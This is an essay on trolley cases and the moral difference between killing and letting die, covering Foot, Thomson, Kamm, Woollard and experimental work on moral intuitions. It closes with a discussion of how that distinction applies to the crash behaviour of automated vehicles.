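# Trolley Cases and the Difference Between Acting and Not Acting in Machine Ethics

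## The trolley cases and the difference between acting and not acting

A trolley case is an imagined dilemma in which an agent can let several people die or intervene so that fewer, different people die. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley (tram) is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Moral philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, and psychologists have used them in experiments since about 2001. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how automated systems should make choices that affect people, have since taken them up, mostly through work on self-driving cars.

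Trolley cases contain very few facts, so a philosopher or an experimenter can change one, keep the rest the same, and see whether the verdict changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls this the contrast strategy. It is needed here because saving the five requires someone to act and sparing the one does not, so the two options differ in more than the number of deaths. A person who hesitates at the switch may be hesitating over the numbers, over who the people are, or over having to act, and a single case cannot separate these.

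### The standard cases

The runaway tram case comes from an essay on abortion by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined a driver who can only steer from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and will take bloody revenge unless someone is punished for a certain crime. The judge can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each can save five people by causing the death of one. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man, and she wanted to know why we judge the two cases differently.

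One existing answer was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that he may not aim at. Foot had once found the arguments for it conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred a different answer, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, while the judge would injure one man in order to aid others.

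Foot was not the first to set a dilemma like this on a railway. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp included one in a questionnaire for undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin, and in his version the one person at risk was the switchman's own child. But the literature began with Foot. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle "the trolley problem" in 1976 and devised most of its famous cases. Thomson saw that Foot's driver is a special case, because he is already driving the trolley. In *The Trolley Problem*, a recent collection of essays, Lillehammer traces how she first replaced him with an innocent passenger and then, in 1985, with a bystander who had no connection to the trolley.

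The case with that bystander is called the switch case. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a driver who sees five workmen ahead, stamps on the brakes, finds that they do not work, and faints. A bystander next to a switch can turn the trolley onto a spur where there is one workman. Thomson's view at the time was that the bystander may throw the switch but is not morally required to.

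In the footbridge case, the agent is on a bridge over a track with no spur, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man, who is leaning over the railing, into its path. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case said that the agent may not push him.

The transplant case grew out of a remark by Foot about killing people for spare parts. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. He declines to be a donor. Everyone Thomson asked said it would be wrong for the surgeon to cut him up anyway.

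The arguments also rely heavily on two other cases. In Foot's gas case, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Foot and Thomson both thought that making the gas was impermissible. In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would circle back and hit the five if the body of the one man on the loop did not stop it. Thomson thought the agent may still turn the trolley, but granted that some people are more uncomfortable with this than with the ordinary switch case.

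In these reports, "everybody" means the people a philosopher happened to ask. Later surveys have found that most people give the same answers in the switch and footbridge cases, but agreement is far from unanimous.

| Case | New threat or redirected one | Death of the one | Physical contact | Who is where | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Redirected | Side effect | No | Five workmen on one track, one on the other | Should steer to the one |
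| Switch | Redirected | Side effect | No | Five workmen ahead, one on the spur | May turn it |
| Loop | Redirected | Means | No | Five on one arm of the loop, one heavy man on the other | May turn it, with more unease |
| Footbridge | Redirected, on Thomson's count | Means | Yes | Five workmen on the track, one man on the bridge | May not push |
| Transplant | New (the operation) | Means | Yes | No tracks: five patients, one healthy visitor | May not operate |
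| Gas | New (the fumes) | Side effect | No | No tracks: five patients, one in another room | May not make the gas |

A death is a side effect if the agent foresees it but does not need it for the rescue, and a means if the rescue works through it. Thomson tried out a rough test for telling the two apart, though she judged it too simple to settle what is permissible. The test is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent at the switch could, since the trolley could be turned onto an empty spur, but the surgeon could not. Foot drew the same contrast: if the man on the track clings to the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not get down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas a judge whose victim is hard to hang has to find another way to kill him.

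No single column of the table matches the column of verdicts. Redirecting an existing threat comes close, but it fails in the footbridge case if Thomson is right that the man who pushes is making the trolley threaten one person instead of five. The difference between side effect and means fails in the loop and gas cases. Physical contact also fails in the gas case, and Thomson gave another reason to doubt it. She imagined an agent who topples the heavy man by wobbling the handrail, without touching him, and she thought this no better than shoving him. This is why philosophers have found the problem so hard to solve, and why a designer who wants to copy "the" human judgement into software cannot do it by encoding a single feature.

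Thomson deliberately made her workmen interchangeable strangers. Her verdict on the switch holds only "other things being equal", and she gave a counterexample in which the five are Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one man to the spur in the hope that someone will turn the trolley onto him. Later researchers have changed the people on the tracks by age, occupation and conduct. They are varying social value, which is the worth that respondents or designers attach to a person because of role, status or conduct. The term describes attitudes, not what anyone's life is really worth.

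The phrase "trolley problem" causes some confusion. In popular use it means the choice at the switch. As Lillehammer points out, philosophers usually mean the puzzle of why two cases with the same number of deaths get different verdicts. For Thomson in 1985, the puzzle was why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Frances Kamm defines the problem more broadly, as the task of explaining exactly what the constraint on harming non-threatening people is. Barbara Fried, a critic, uses the label for a whole style of moral philosophy built on tidy thought experiments with fixed outcomes. "Trolley case" is a less ambiguous term for the dilemma alone.

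### Omissions and defaults

The default course is what happens if the agent does nothing. In the switch case, the trolley continues along its track and kills the five people. An agent commits an omission when it could have acted but does not, so the default course continues. A person asleep in the next town has not committed an omission, because she could not have reached the switch.

Some omissions do not count as allowing something to happen. For Foot, an agent allows something only if a sequence of events is already under way and the agent could do something to stop it. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils the evening by an omission, rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. The tram driver is a harder case. If he does nothing, he drives his tram into five people, and both Foot and Thomson would say that he kills them. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody.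 Physically the two men are doing the same thing, so we cannot tell whether someone has killed just from whether he has moved.

The act-omission asymmetry is the judgement that causing a harm by acting is worse than allowing an equal harm by not acting. This moral claim may be right, and philosophers have given serious arguments on both sides. It also comes in different strengths. Someone who thinks causing a death is three times as bad as allowing one accepts the asymmetry but will still throw the switch, because causing one death is then less bad than allowing five. Condemning the bystander on this ground requires the much stronger thesis that killing one is worse than letting five die, which Thomson set out to refute. So a person who approves of turning the trolley may still accept the asymmetry.

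Omission bias, by contrast, is a preference for not acting that persists even when the framing is reversed and not acting brings the opposite outcome. It is a pattern across choices, so it can't be identified from a single one. Paired framing detects it by presenting a choice twice, with the default reversed the second time.

In another of Foot's cases, a hospital has just enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs a massive dose or five patients who need a fifth of it each. Now suppose that an automatic pump will give all of the drug to the one patient unless a doctor presses a button to share it among the five. In a second version, the pump will share the drug among the five unless she presses the button to give it all to the one. A doctor who wants to save as many people as possible presses the button in the first version but not in the second. If she presses it in neither,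 she lets five people die in the first version and one in the second, and all her two choices have in common is that she didn't press the button. A rule against killing does not easily explain these choices, because on Foot's view she is only choosing whom to aid.

The same pattern is harder to interpret in trolley cases. In the reversed case, the trolley is heading for the one man, and a switch would send it into the five. Someone who refuses to touch the switch in both this version and the original might simply prefer inaction, or he might believe that he must never kill, however many lives are at stake. Reversing the default separates a preference about outcomes from a preference for not acting, but it does not show why a person prefers not to act. We should not call that preference a "bias" before we know the reason for it.

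### What the moral theories imply at the switch

Consequentialists judge what we do by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure those results in well-being. Lillehammer notes that strict act consequentialists, who apply the standard directly to each act, see no morally basic difference between the driver and the judge, and think both should minimise the harm, all else being equal. It would therefore be wrong for the bystander not to throw the switch. By the same reasoning, the agent should push the man off the bridge if the facts are really as stipulated. Indirect consequentialists avoid this last step by judging rules by their results and acts only by those rules. They can forbid the surgeon to operate because a rule permitting it would do more harm than good, and their view of the switch depends on which rule for runaway threats would have the best results.

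According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, deontological theories concern which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and their defenders oppose consequentialism. These theories typically include a categorical prohibition on killing innocent people. Many deontologists nonetheless think the bystander may turn the trolley. Thomson, arguing from rights, thought so in 1985 but later concluded that he may not. Kamm thinks he may. In Lillehammer's collection, Peter Graham argues that the bystander is free to refrain, against Helen Frowe, who has argued that he must turn it.

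Empirical studies use "utilitarian" as shorthand for the option that leaves fewer people dead, and "deontological" for the option that respects a rule against killing, usually by not acting. These labels describe the answer a person gives, not the moral theory they hold. Thomson, who was not a utilitarian, made the utilitarian choice at the switch in 1985. Guy Kahane and Jim Everett, also writing in Lillehammer's collection, warn that some responses psychologists classify as "utilitarian" have only a tenuous connection with what philosophers mean by the word.

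### From the bystander to the designer

Unlike these agents, a designer of an automated vehicle, one whose software drives without continuous human control, makes her decisions in advance and away from the scene. She decides for many situations at once and rarely knows who will die. Foot herself remarked that in real life the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to be killed. Sven Nyholm, who writes on self-driving cars in Lillehammer's collection, still thinks the comparison with trolley cases is worth making, partly because seeing where it fails helps to show what matters in the ethics of these vehicles.

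Two questions remain. The first is what we can learn from trolley cases about the moral difference, if there is one, between acting and not acting. The second, which an answer to the first does not settle, is whether someone who has to decide what a machine does by default may rely on that difference.

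## Philosophical arguments about killing and letting die

Philosophers have mostly used the contrast strategy to test whether killing is worse than letting die, comparing pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die. These cases are often grotesque. Kauppinen explains in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that any credible principle gives plausible answers in ordinary life, so philosophers need extraordinary cases to tell two principles apart.

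### Two drownings

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, James Rachels (1975) devised the best-known pair of cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit if his young cousin dies, and he sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan. Before Jones can touch him, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Smith kills and Jones lets die, but they have the same motive and the result is the same. Rachels thought we would condemn Jones just as severely, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He was arguing against the medical rule that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one.

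Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, lists Rachels with Michael Tooley and Jonathan Bennett among the philosophers who deny that the distinction matters. She had conceded part of their case in 1967, when she wrote that a man can murder his aged relatives by starving them as well as by poisoning them. But her later essay also gives a pair of cases that supports the distinction. Rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere, but they may not drive over him if he is trapped on the road ahead. He dies in both cases, and the rescuers don't want him dead in either.

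Our judgements about both pairs of cases can be right. Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, pointed out that Rachels can generalise from his drownings only if each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to its moral standing, regardless of its other features. But features may interact, as when a lit match causes an explosion only if the room is full of gas. Smith and Jones both want the boy dead, and Jones could have saved him easily and safely, so perhaps these facts already make their conduct so wrong that the difference between killing and letting die has no further effect. If so, we can't infer from the drownings that the difference is also irrelevant for a bystander who wishes nobody harm.

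Kagan's objection applies equally to Foot's rescue cases, which cannot show that killing is always worse than letting die. A well-matched pair of cases can refute the claim that a feature always matters, or the claim that it never does, but explaining when and why it matters requires a theory.

### Double effect

The oldest of these theories is the doctrine of double effect. As Foot explained it, we directly intend our ends and the means we choose to reach them, while we only "obliquely" intend what we foresee. In trolley cases the argument runs as follows:

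1. It is wrong to intend an innocent person's death, even as a means to something good.
2. It is sometimes permissible to cause a death that one foresees but does not intend, if the good achieved is great enough.
3. The bystander at the switch only foresees the death of the one, whereas the agent on the footbridge uses it to stop the trolley.
4. So the bystander may turn the trolley, and the agent on the footbridge may not push.

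The doctrine of double effect does not excuse every unintended death. Foot's example is merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They wanted money and did not want anyone to die, but they were still murderers. Foot also saw the doctrine's appeal. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one. If only the number of victims matters, anyone wicked enough can make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening something worse. The doctrine lets us refuse, because we would foresee the torture of the five without intending it.

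One difficulty is deciding which effects of an act someone intends. Foot imagined potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. If they blast him out with dynamite, they can hardly claim that they meant only to move him and not to kill him. But the agent on the footbridge could say something similar, since he needs a heavy object on the track and would be glad if the man survived. A defender has to say that we also intend effects that are close enough to what we aim at. Foot asked what the test of closeness was, but left the question open.

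The doctrine also gives the wrong answer in two of the standard cases. It would permit the hospital to make the gas but forbid the bystander to turn the trolley onto the loop. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a driver who turns his trolley away from the five only because the man on the other track is his enemy. He is a bad man because he intends a death, but she thinks he may still turn the trolley. If she is right, an agent's intention does not determine whether the act is permissible.

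### Foot's two duties

Foot replaced the contrast between intending and foreseeing with one between negative duties, which require us to refrain from things like killing and robbing, and positive duties, which require us to help. She extended the term "positive duty" to cover charity.

1. The duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them.
2. Someone who cannot avoid injuring people should do the least injury he can.
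3. The driver will injure people whichever way he steers, while the judge, the surgeon and the hospital with the gas would injure one person to aid others.
4. So the driver should steer towards the one, and the others cannot justify what they do by appealing to his case.

Foot held that a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children, but she declined to say that injuring someone could never be justified, however many lives it saved. Her distinction between negative and positive duties also does not correspond exactly to the distinction between acting and not acting. For example, if we withhold food from a beggar because we want his body for medical research, we only let him die, but she was inclined to call that a breach of a negative duty.

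Philippa Foot thought we are bound to give a scarce drug to five patients rather than to one. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a short reply, asking whom we would wrong by giving it to the one. She argued that none of the five could say the drug was owed to him, and that it would not be wasted. She accepted that "because they are more" is a good reason for helping the five, but denied that we act badly if we help the one instead.

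Thomson's switch case was the more damaging objection to Foot's distinction between killing and letting die. The bystander must either turn the trolley and kill one person or let five die, and the surgeon in the transplant case has the same choice. The distinction therefore cannot explain why most people think the bystander may act but the surgeon may not. Kamm argues that it also permits too much. Suppose the driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into its path. He will kill five people if he does not press it and one if he does, so by Foot's reasoning he should press it. Kamm considers this as wrong as the transplant.

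### Thomson's first answer: redirecting a threat

In 1985 Thomson looked for the answer in the way the bystander saves the five.

1. An agent may save a larger number of people at the cost of a smaller number if he makes something that already threatens the larger group threaten the smaller one instead, and if the steps he takes to do this do not themselves infringe anyone's rights.
2. The bystander does exactly this. The trolley infringes the workman's rights when it hits him, but the bystander infringes nobody's rights by throwing a switch.
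3. The agent on the footbridge has to shove a man off a bridge, and the surgeon has to cut one open.
4. So the bystander may act, and the other two may not.

The gas case also fits, because the fumes are a new threat. The loop case fits too, because the bystander does just what he does in the switch case, and Thomson could not believe that a little extra track beyond the workman made a great moral difference. Her proposal matches all six standard verdicts.

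A principle that permits only redirecting an existing threat still appears too narrow. In an example from Kamm, a trolley is heading toward five people seated on a large turntable. Nobody can divert the trolley, but a bystander can turn the table to move the five out of its way. Their weight in the new position will start a rockfall that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table, although he would be moving people rather than a threat, and the rocks never endangered the five.

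### Thomson's second answer: the bystander may not turn it

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew the verdict that had made the problem. She gave the bystander a third option. He can send the trolley right, where it will kill one workman, or left, where he is standing himself, or he can leave it alone. The argument, as Kamm reconstructs it, is this:

1. If someone can save five people by killing himself, he must not save them by killing another person instead.
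2. He may let the five die if the only permissible way to save them is to kill himself.
3. So the bystander with three options may not turn the trolley onto the workman, and may leave it alone.
4. Someone who would refuse to pay a price himself cannot decently make another person pay it just because he has no opportunity to pay it himself.
5. So the bystander with two options may not turn the trolley either.

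This argument leaves out the bystander who would gladly have died for the five. Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, therefore reads the conclusion as applying to people who would not sacrifice themselves. To cover bystanders who would, Thomson added that the workman may not be an altruist, has no duty to be one, and has not consented to die. Her new view was that Foot was right. The driver may turn the trolley because he would otherwise kill the five, but the bystander may not, because he would otherwise only let them die. She thought people judge differently because they react to how drastic an assault is, and throwing a switch does not look like a drastic assault.

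Kamm's best objection concerns the difference between refusing to volunteer and imposing a loss on someone. Suppose I can put a shield around the five, and the trolley will bounce off it and kill one other person. She thinks I may do this even if I would not, and need not, do it when the trolley would bounce towards me. Her other example involves no killing. I need not give up my life preserver to save five people from drowning, but I may throw a spare one to the five when a sixth person needs it too. I would be imposing on the sixth a loss that I would refuse to bear myself. If that were enough to make my choice wrong, we could hardly ever choose whom to rescue.

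Shaver challenges the argument from consent in *Character and the Trolley*. He observes that people who approve of turning the trolley already know that the workman did not consent, and still think the deaths of the five worse. He adds that if the argument worked, the third option would be unnecessary. Kamm also doubts Thomson's explanation of the common verdict. Suppose the bystander could knock the first trolley off course only by steering a second one into it, and the second would run someone over on the way. He would "merely" be turning a trolley, but Kamm doubts that people would approve.

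Thomson's appeal to self-sacrifice is not enough by itself, because she also needs the difference between killing and letting die as a premise to avoid condemning ordinary rescues. This does not prove that the bystander may turn the trolley.

### Kamm on how the harm comes about

Kamm thinks how the death comes about matters more than who turns the trolley. For the five, being free of the trolley consists in its having moved away and is not a further effect of that movement. The death of the one therefore results from something that is already the rescue or part of it. In the gas case, making the gas is a separate step that will later cause the five to recover, and this step kills directly through its fumes. In the footbridge case, the harm to the man causes the rescue.

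Roughly, Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm allows a lesser harm that results from the greater good, or from something that constitutes part of that good. It forbids a lesser harm that is a mere means to the good or is directly caused by one. Harm that a mere means causes indirectly can be permissible. For example, Kamm thinks a hospital could use a gas that was harmless in itself to save patients, even if the gas stirred the air so that dormant germs drifted into another room and killed a patient there.

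Her principle is harder to apply to the loop case, but it permits turning the trolley there. The turn frees the five from every danger they already faced, and the workman's body only blocks a new danger that the turn created. Now suppose that a runaway tractor is also heading for the five, and that the trolley, once turned, will hit a man whose body stops the tractor. Her principle forbids the turn in this case, because the tractor was already a threat to the five and they can't be saved from it without harming the man.

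Kamm found counterexamples to her own principle. In one, the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor. The man on the side track still dies, but his death does not help to stop either vehicle. Turning the trolley seems permissible, although the principle as stated rules it out. In another, the trolley is heading for eight people, and the bystander can turn it either towards one man or towards a machine that the bystander owns and that is keeping five patients alive. She thinks he should wreck the machine and let the five die. She gives the difference between killing and letting die more weight than four lives in this case, yet she still allows the bystander to kill one person to save five in the ordinary switch case. She tentatively explains that people on a track have a complaint if a trolley hits them, while people who depend on someone's optional help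 have none if he withdraws it.

| Account | Driver | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Transplant | Gas | A further case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fails | The driver who turns to kill an enemy |
| Foot's duties | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits | The driver who can topple a man |
| Thomson, 1985 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | The turntable |
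| Thomson, 2008 | Fits | Rejects the verdict | Rejects the verdict | Fits | Fits | Fits | The driver who can topple a man |
| Kamm's principle | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | The trolley that switches off a tractor |

Two of the accounts fit all six standard cases but fail on a seventh, so fitting the six is weak evidence for a principle. Kamm expects this and warns that even her many cases will not be enough. Her answer about killing and letting die, however, does not depend on the details of her principle. Someone who would otherwise kill the five may have a duty to turn the trolley, and may have to make great sacrifices to avoid killing them. A bystander has no such duty but is also permitted to turn it. On this view, the distinction between killing and letting die affects how much morality demands of an agent, but usually not what the agent may do to other people.

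### Woollard's defence of the distinction

Foot more or less assumed that injuring is worse than failing to aid. In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Fiona Woollard tries to explain why. On her analysis, an agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and allows it if his behaviour is relevant in some other way, typically because he failed to block it with an obstacle. Removing an obstacle can count as either, depending partly on who the obstacle belonged to. That would help explain why Kamm's bystander, who wrecks his own life-support machine, seems to let his patients die.

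Woollard's defence of the distinction starts from what it takes for a body, or anything else, to belong to someone. My body is not really mine if other people may damage it whenever that would do more good elsewhere, so there must be a constraint against doing harm. The same is true if I must always use it to meet other people's needs, so I must sometimes be free to allow harm.

Woollard's argument gives a reason for the asymmetry, which the matched pairs could not. It accounts well for the transplant case, and for the bystander's freedom not to throw himself in front of the trolley. It doesn't explain why the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman, since the workman's body is his own too. Explaining that requires something like Thomson's first answer or Kamm's principle. A consequentialist can also reply that firm rules about who controls whose body have good results, and that we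 can keep them without thinking killing is worse in itself than letting die. The freedom to allow harm also protects an agent with a body and a life of its own, so the argument may not apply to a machine.

### Are the verdicts evidence?

Every argument so far relies at some point on a verdict about an imaginary case. If such verdicts are evidence, they should not depend on the order or wording of the cases, but in many experiments on the general public they have depended on both. Edouard Machery, whose 2017 critique Kauppinen sets out to answer, concludes that we should suspend judgement about philosophical cases altogether. He accepts everyday moral judgement, but argues that trolley cases are unlike anything we have practised on and separate features that normally go together. For instance, violence usually does more harm than good, but in the footbridge case it saves four lives on balance.

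A common reply is that the experimenters should have asked philosophers, who train for years on cases like these. Timothy Williamson, for one, thinks we should presume that philosophers are better at them. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this reply works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less sensitive to irrelevant details. They gave the switch case to 49 professional philosophers at a conference. When the bystander was "you", 89% said that throwing the switch was permissible, but only 64% did when he was "John". Undergraduates in an earlier study with the same vignette had leaned the other way, with 65% approving for "you" and 90% for "John". The philosophers' intuitions did differ from the students', but they were just as sensitive to the wording.

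The sample was small and included philosophers of every specialism, so the result is weak evidence about ethicists in particular. It also may not show a bias, because philosophers know things about themselves that they do not know about John, as Joanna Demaree-Cotton has noted. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman's results, which Kauppinen reports, are harder to dismiss. They asked philosophers how bad it was to turn the trolley and how bad it was to push the man. Among those who read the switch case first, 54% rated the two acts equally bad, compared with 73% of those who read the footbridge case first. In a second study, they asked participants to reflect carefully and imposed a 15-second delay before each question. The figures fell to about 23% and 39%, but the order of the cases still affected the ratings.

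Kauppinen replies that questionnaires remove the context that expert judgement needs. Thomson's readers meet the switch case while they are wondering whether it is always wrong to kill rather than let die, and they know which principle the case is meant to test. Survey respondents get only the story, with nothing at stake. He also objects that these two studies asked how bad an act is, when the philosophical question is whether it is permissible. These are fair criticisms of the experiments, but they do not show that philosophers judge well under better conditions. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues have argued that experts in other fields improve because they get feedback on their mistakes, and philosophers get no comparable feedback on their verdicts about the loop case. Regina Rini suggested to Kauppinen that people are also most likely to be biased when they have a theory in mind. He grants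 this, and doubts that we can test for such expertise except by judging other people's judgements ourselves, which a sceptic has no reason to accept as a test.

Kauppinen cites evidence that people hold the verdict on the footbridge more firmly than the verdict on the switch, and in several studies people became less willing to turn the trolley after first considering a case in which someone is pushed into its path. The footbridge verdict can also change with context. Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer found that 32% of ethicists accepted pushing the man when they read the footbridge case first, and 55% when they had just read a case with six options. Still, the less stable verdict, on the switch, is the one that Thomson used against Foot in 1985 and gave up in 2008. Foot's simple distinction is therefore more plausible than the table suggests, although it would have to account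 for Kamm's case of the driver and his button.

Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested the more cautious position that perhaps we can trust our sense of what counts for or against an act, even if we cannot trust our overall verdicts. In two online experiments with about 200 people each, Andow asked whether causing a bystander's death counted against acting, and whether preventing five deaths counted in favour. Changing "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference. But roughly a quarter of the participants did not agree that the death counted against acting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such principles are self-evident. In any case, a consequentialist would accept both statements, since neither implies that a death we cause counts for more than a death we allow.

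## Whether a programmed machine can merely let harm happen

The agents in all these cases are people who choose on the spot. An automated vehicle's response to an emergency depends on earlier human choices, so we first need to say whose choice we are judging. The vehicle's software selects a response at the moment of danger. Long before that, a designer settled how it would select, either by writing a rule or by training the software on examples. In between, an operator, who may be a private owner or a fleet company, put the vehicle into service on certain roads. A single death can involve an omission at one of these levels and an act at another. If a car stays in its lane and hits someone, its software did not change the car's course, but somebody may have written the instruction to stay in lane.

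A designer can't avoid the question by leaving crashes out of the program. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a vehicle will react in some way to an unavoidable crash, and that if nobody has planned the reaction, the general setup of the vehicle's controls will determine it.

### Driver or bystander

Suppose five pedestrians run into the road, too close to an automated vehicle for it to stop, and it can avoid them only by swerving into one person at the roadside. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* calls such a scenario only "similar-seeming" to the switch case. The caution is justified because the person who turns the trolley might be its driver or a bystander, and philosophers disagree about which of them the vehicle resembles.

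Thomson's bystander has no connection to the trolley, but a vehicle's software controls the object that is about to hit someone. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* describes a car whose sensors detect a pedestrian too late because a parked truck hid her. Braking will not prevent the collision, nor will swerving right, because the car would bounce off parked cars. Swerving left may send it into oncoming traffic. Nobody built the car to kill, but its physical structure makes it able to, and it will endanger somebody whichever response the software selects. Foot's tram driver is in the same position. If the comparison holds, a vehicle that stays on course toward five pedestrians kills them and does not merely let them die. On Foot's view, it should therefore swerve.

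Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), gives an example from ordinary driving that supports this. A car skids towards a pedestrian, and the driver is too distracted or too frightened to swerve. She only refrained from acting, but we would still say that she harmed him. Woollard thinks this is because we identify drivers so closely with their cars that we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

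Warren Quinn had already argued that a person can do harm through an object while remaining inactive. In his example, an agent is on a train to rescue five people, and a man is on the track ahead. The agent can stop the train by pulling a cord, but then he will reach the five too late. Quinn thought that if the agent deliberately lets the train run on, he harms the man, because he controls the train and intends it to continue. Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test. If a log is rolling towards my enemy and I don't block it with a stone because I want him hurt, I may have behaved very badly, but I have only allowed the harm. And the frightened driver does harm without intending it.

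Woollard's example shows that failing to act can be a way of doing harm. But nobody has quite the same relationship to an automated vehicle as a driver has to an ordinary car, so the example leaves open who does the harm when nobody is driving.

Hübner and White accept that Foot might treat the vehicle as a driver, but they deny that it should always minimise deaths, because swerving can harm someone who was safe. They are replying to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued that all cars should be required to minimise harm. Gogoll and Müller reasoned that if owners could choose their own settings, each would do better with a car that protected its occupants however much this harmed others, whatever the other owners chose. But if every owner chose such a car, everyone would be worse off than if all cars minimised harm. They concluded that a self-interested person who cannot know what position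 she will occupy in a future crash should want the law to impose harm minimisation on everybody.

Hübner and White compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's argument for average utilitarianism. Suppose a person has an equal chance, 1/N, of occupying each of N positions in a society, and position i has utility Uᵢ. Her expected utility, Σ(1/N)Uᵢ, equals the average utility, (ΣUᵢ)/N. She therefore does best for herself by choosing the arrangement with the highest average.

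The same reasoning supports John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random for surgeons to kill, so that the organs of each can save two or more patients. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, yet we find it unacceptable to sacrifice a healthy person this way. Hübner and White think the crash rule has the same flaw, since its calculation ignores whether a person was in danger to begin with. Gogoll and Müller say in a footnote that it still needs to be clarified whether the rule covers pedestrians. But their reasoning doesn't allow them to exclude pedestrians, because any of us could be the person on the pavement.

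Hübner and White would minimise harm only among the people already "involved" in a crash, and give the "uninvolved" special protection. They offer two ways to draw this line without choosing between them. On the rights reading, a person is uninvolved if she would be unaffected if no action were taken. The claims reading comes from a case Thomson published in 1976, in which five workmen on the main track know the danger and have accepted higher wages for it. The man on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a guarantee of safety. Thomson thought the picnicker had the stronger claim against the mayor, and that the mayor should therefore let the five die. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they stayed out of traffic and could reasonably expect to be safe.

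These readings give different rules. A motorist in the next lane is uninvolved on the rights reading, because the car would have missed him, but involved on the claims reading, because he joined the traffic and accepted its risks. A customer at a roadside café is uninvolved on both readings, unless the car is already heading for the café, in which case only the rights reading counts her as involved. It seems odd that she would lose her special protection just because the car is heading for her, which is a reason to prefer the claims reading.

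The rights reading also requires a default course. A trolley follows its rails if nobody acts, but a car needs constant small corrections to stay in its lane. The phrase "if no action were taken" has no clear meaning for a car until somebody, usually the designer, decides which behaviour counts as the default.

Hübner and White suggest that the designer is more like Thomson's bystander than Foot's driver. This is doubtful, because the bystander just happens to be near the switch, while the designer helped to make the machine that is now out of control. Even if they are right, the comparison does not support a rule against swerving, since in 1985 Thomson allowed her bystander to turn the trolley. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how we could justify saying that vehicles should not swerve if we accept that the trolley should be diverted in an apparently similar case.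 A defender of the rule could adopt Thomson's later view, on which the bystander may not turn the trolley either. Otherwise, they have to find another difference between the cases, such as in people's claims.

### What survives without a human agent

Woollard's argument from ownership of one's body supports both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. When the agent is a machine, the argument supports the constraint better than the permission.

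A pedestrian's body still belongs to her when nobody is driving, so she still needs protection. But a machine may not be able to violate her rights, just as rain does not violate mine when it soaks me. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, think autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to human agents. They think machines are not conscious and so lack the beliefs and desires needed to act for a reason. But they find it hard to see how designing a machine that will kill someone could be less wrong than killing her oneself. Christian List, by contrast, thinks automated vehicles are intentional agents and that engineers could feasibly make them morally responsible.

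Woollard's argument does not depend on settling this dispute. She argues that we may extend the constraint by convention, as we perhaps already have with ordinary cars. We could treat some person as doing whatever the vehicle does, or treat the vehicle as if it were an agent. She also wonders whether we are negotiating new moral distinctions rather than just applying old ones.

Woollard does reject any convention under which the constraint lapses altogether. In an example she adapted from Kamm, an automated vehicle is taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and an innocent pedestrian is stuck in front of it. The passenger will die from the delay if the vehicle stops, but the vehicle will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard thinks it clearly has to stop. One person dies either way, so the number of deaths does not explain her verdict. The simplest explanation is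 that continuing would count as doing harm. The vehicle would then do harm by carrying on and allow harm by braking, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between acting and not acting.

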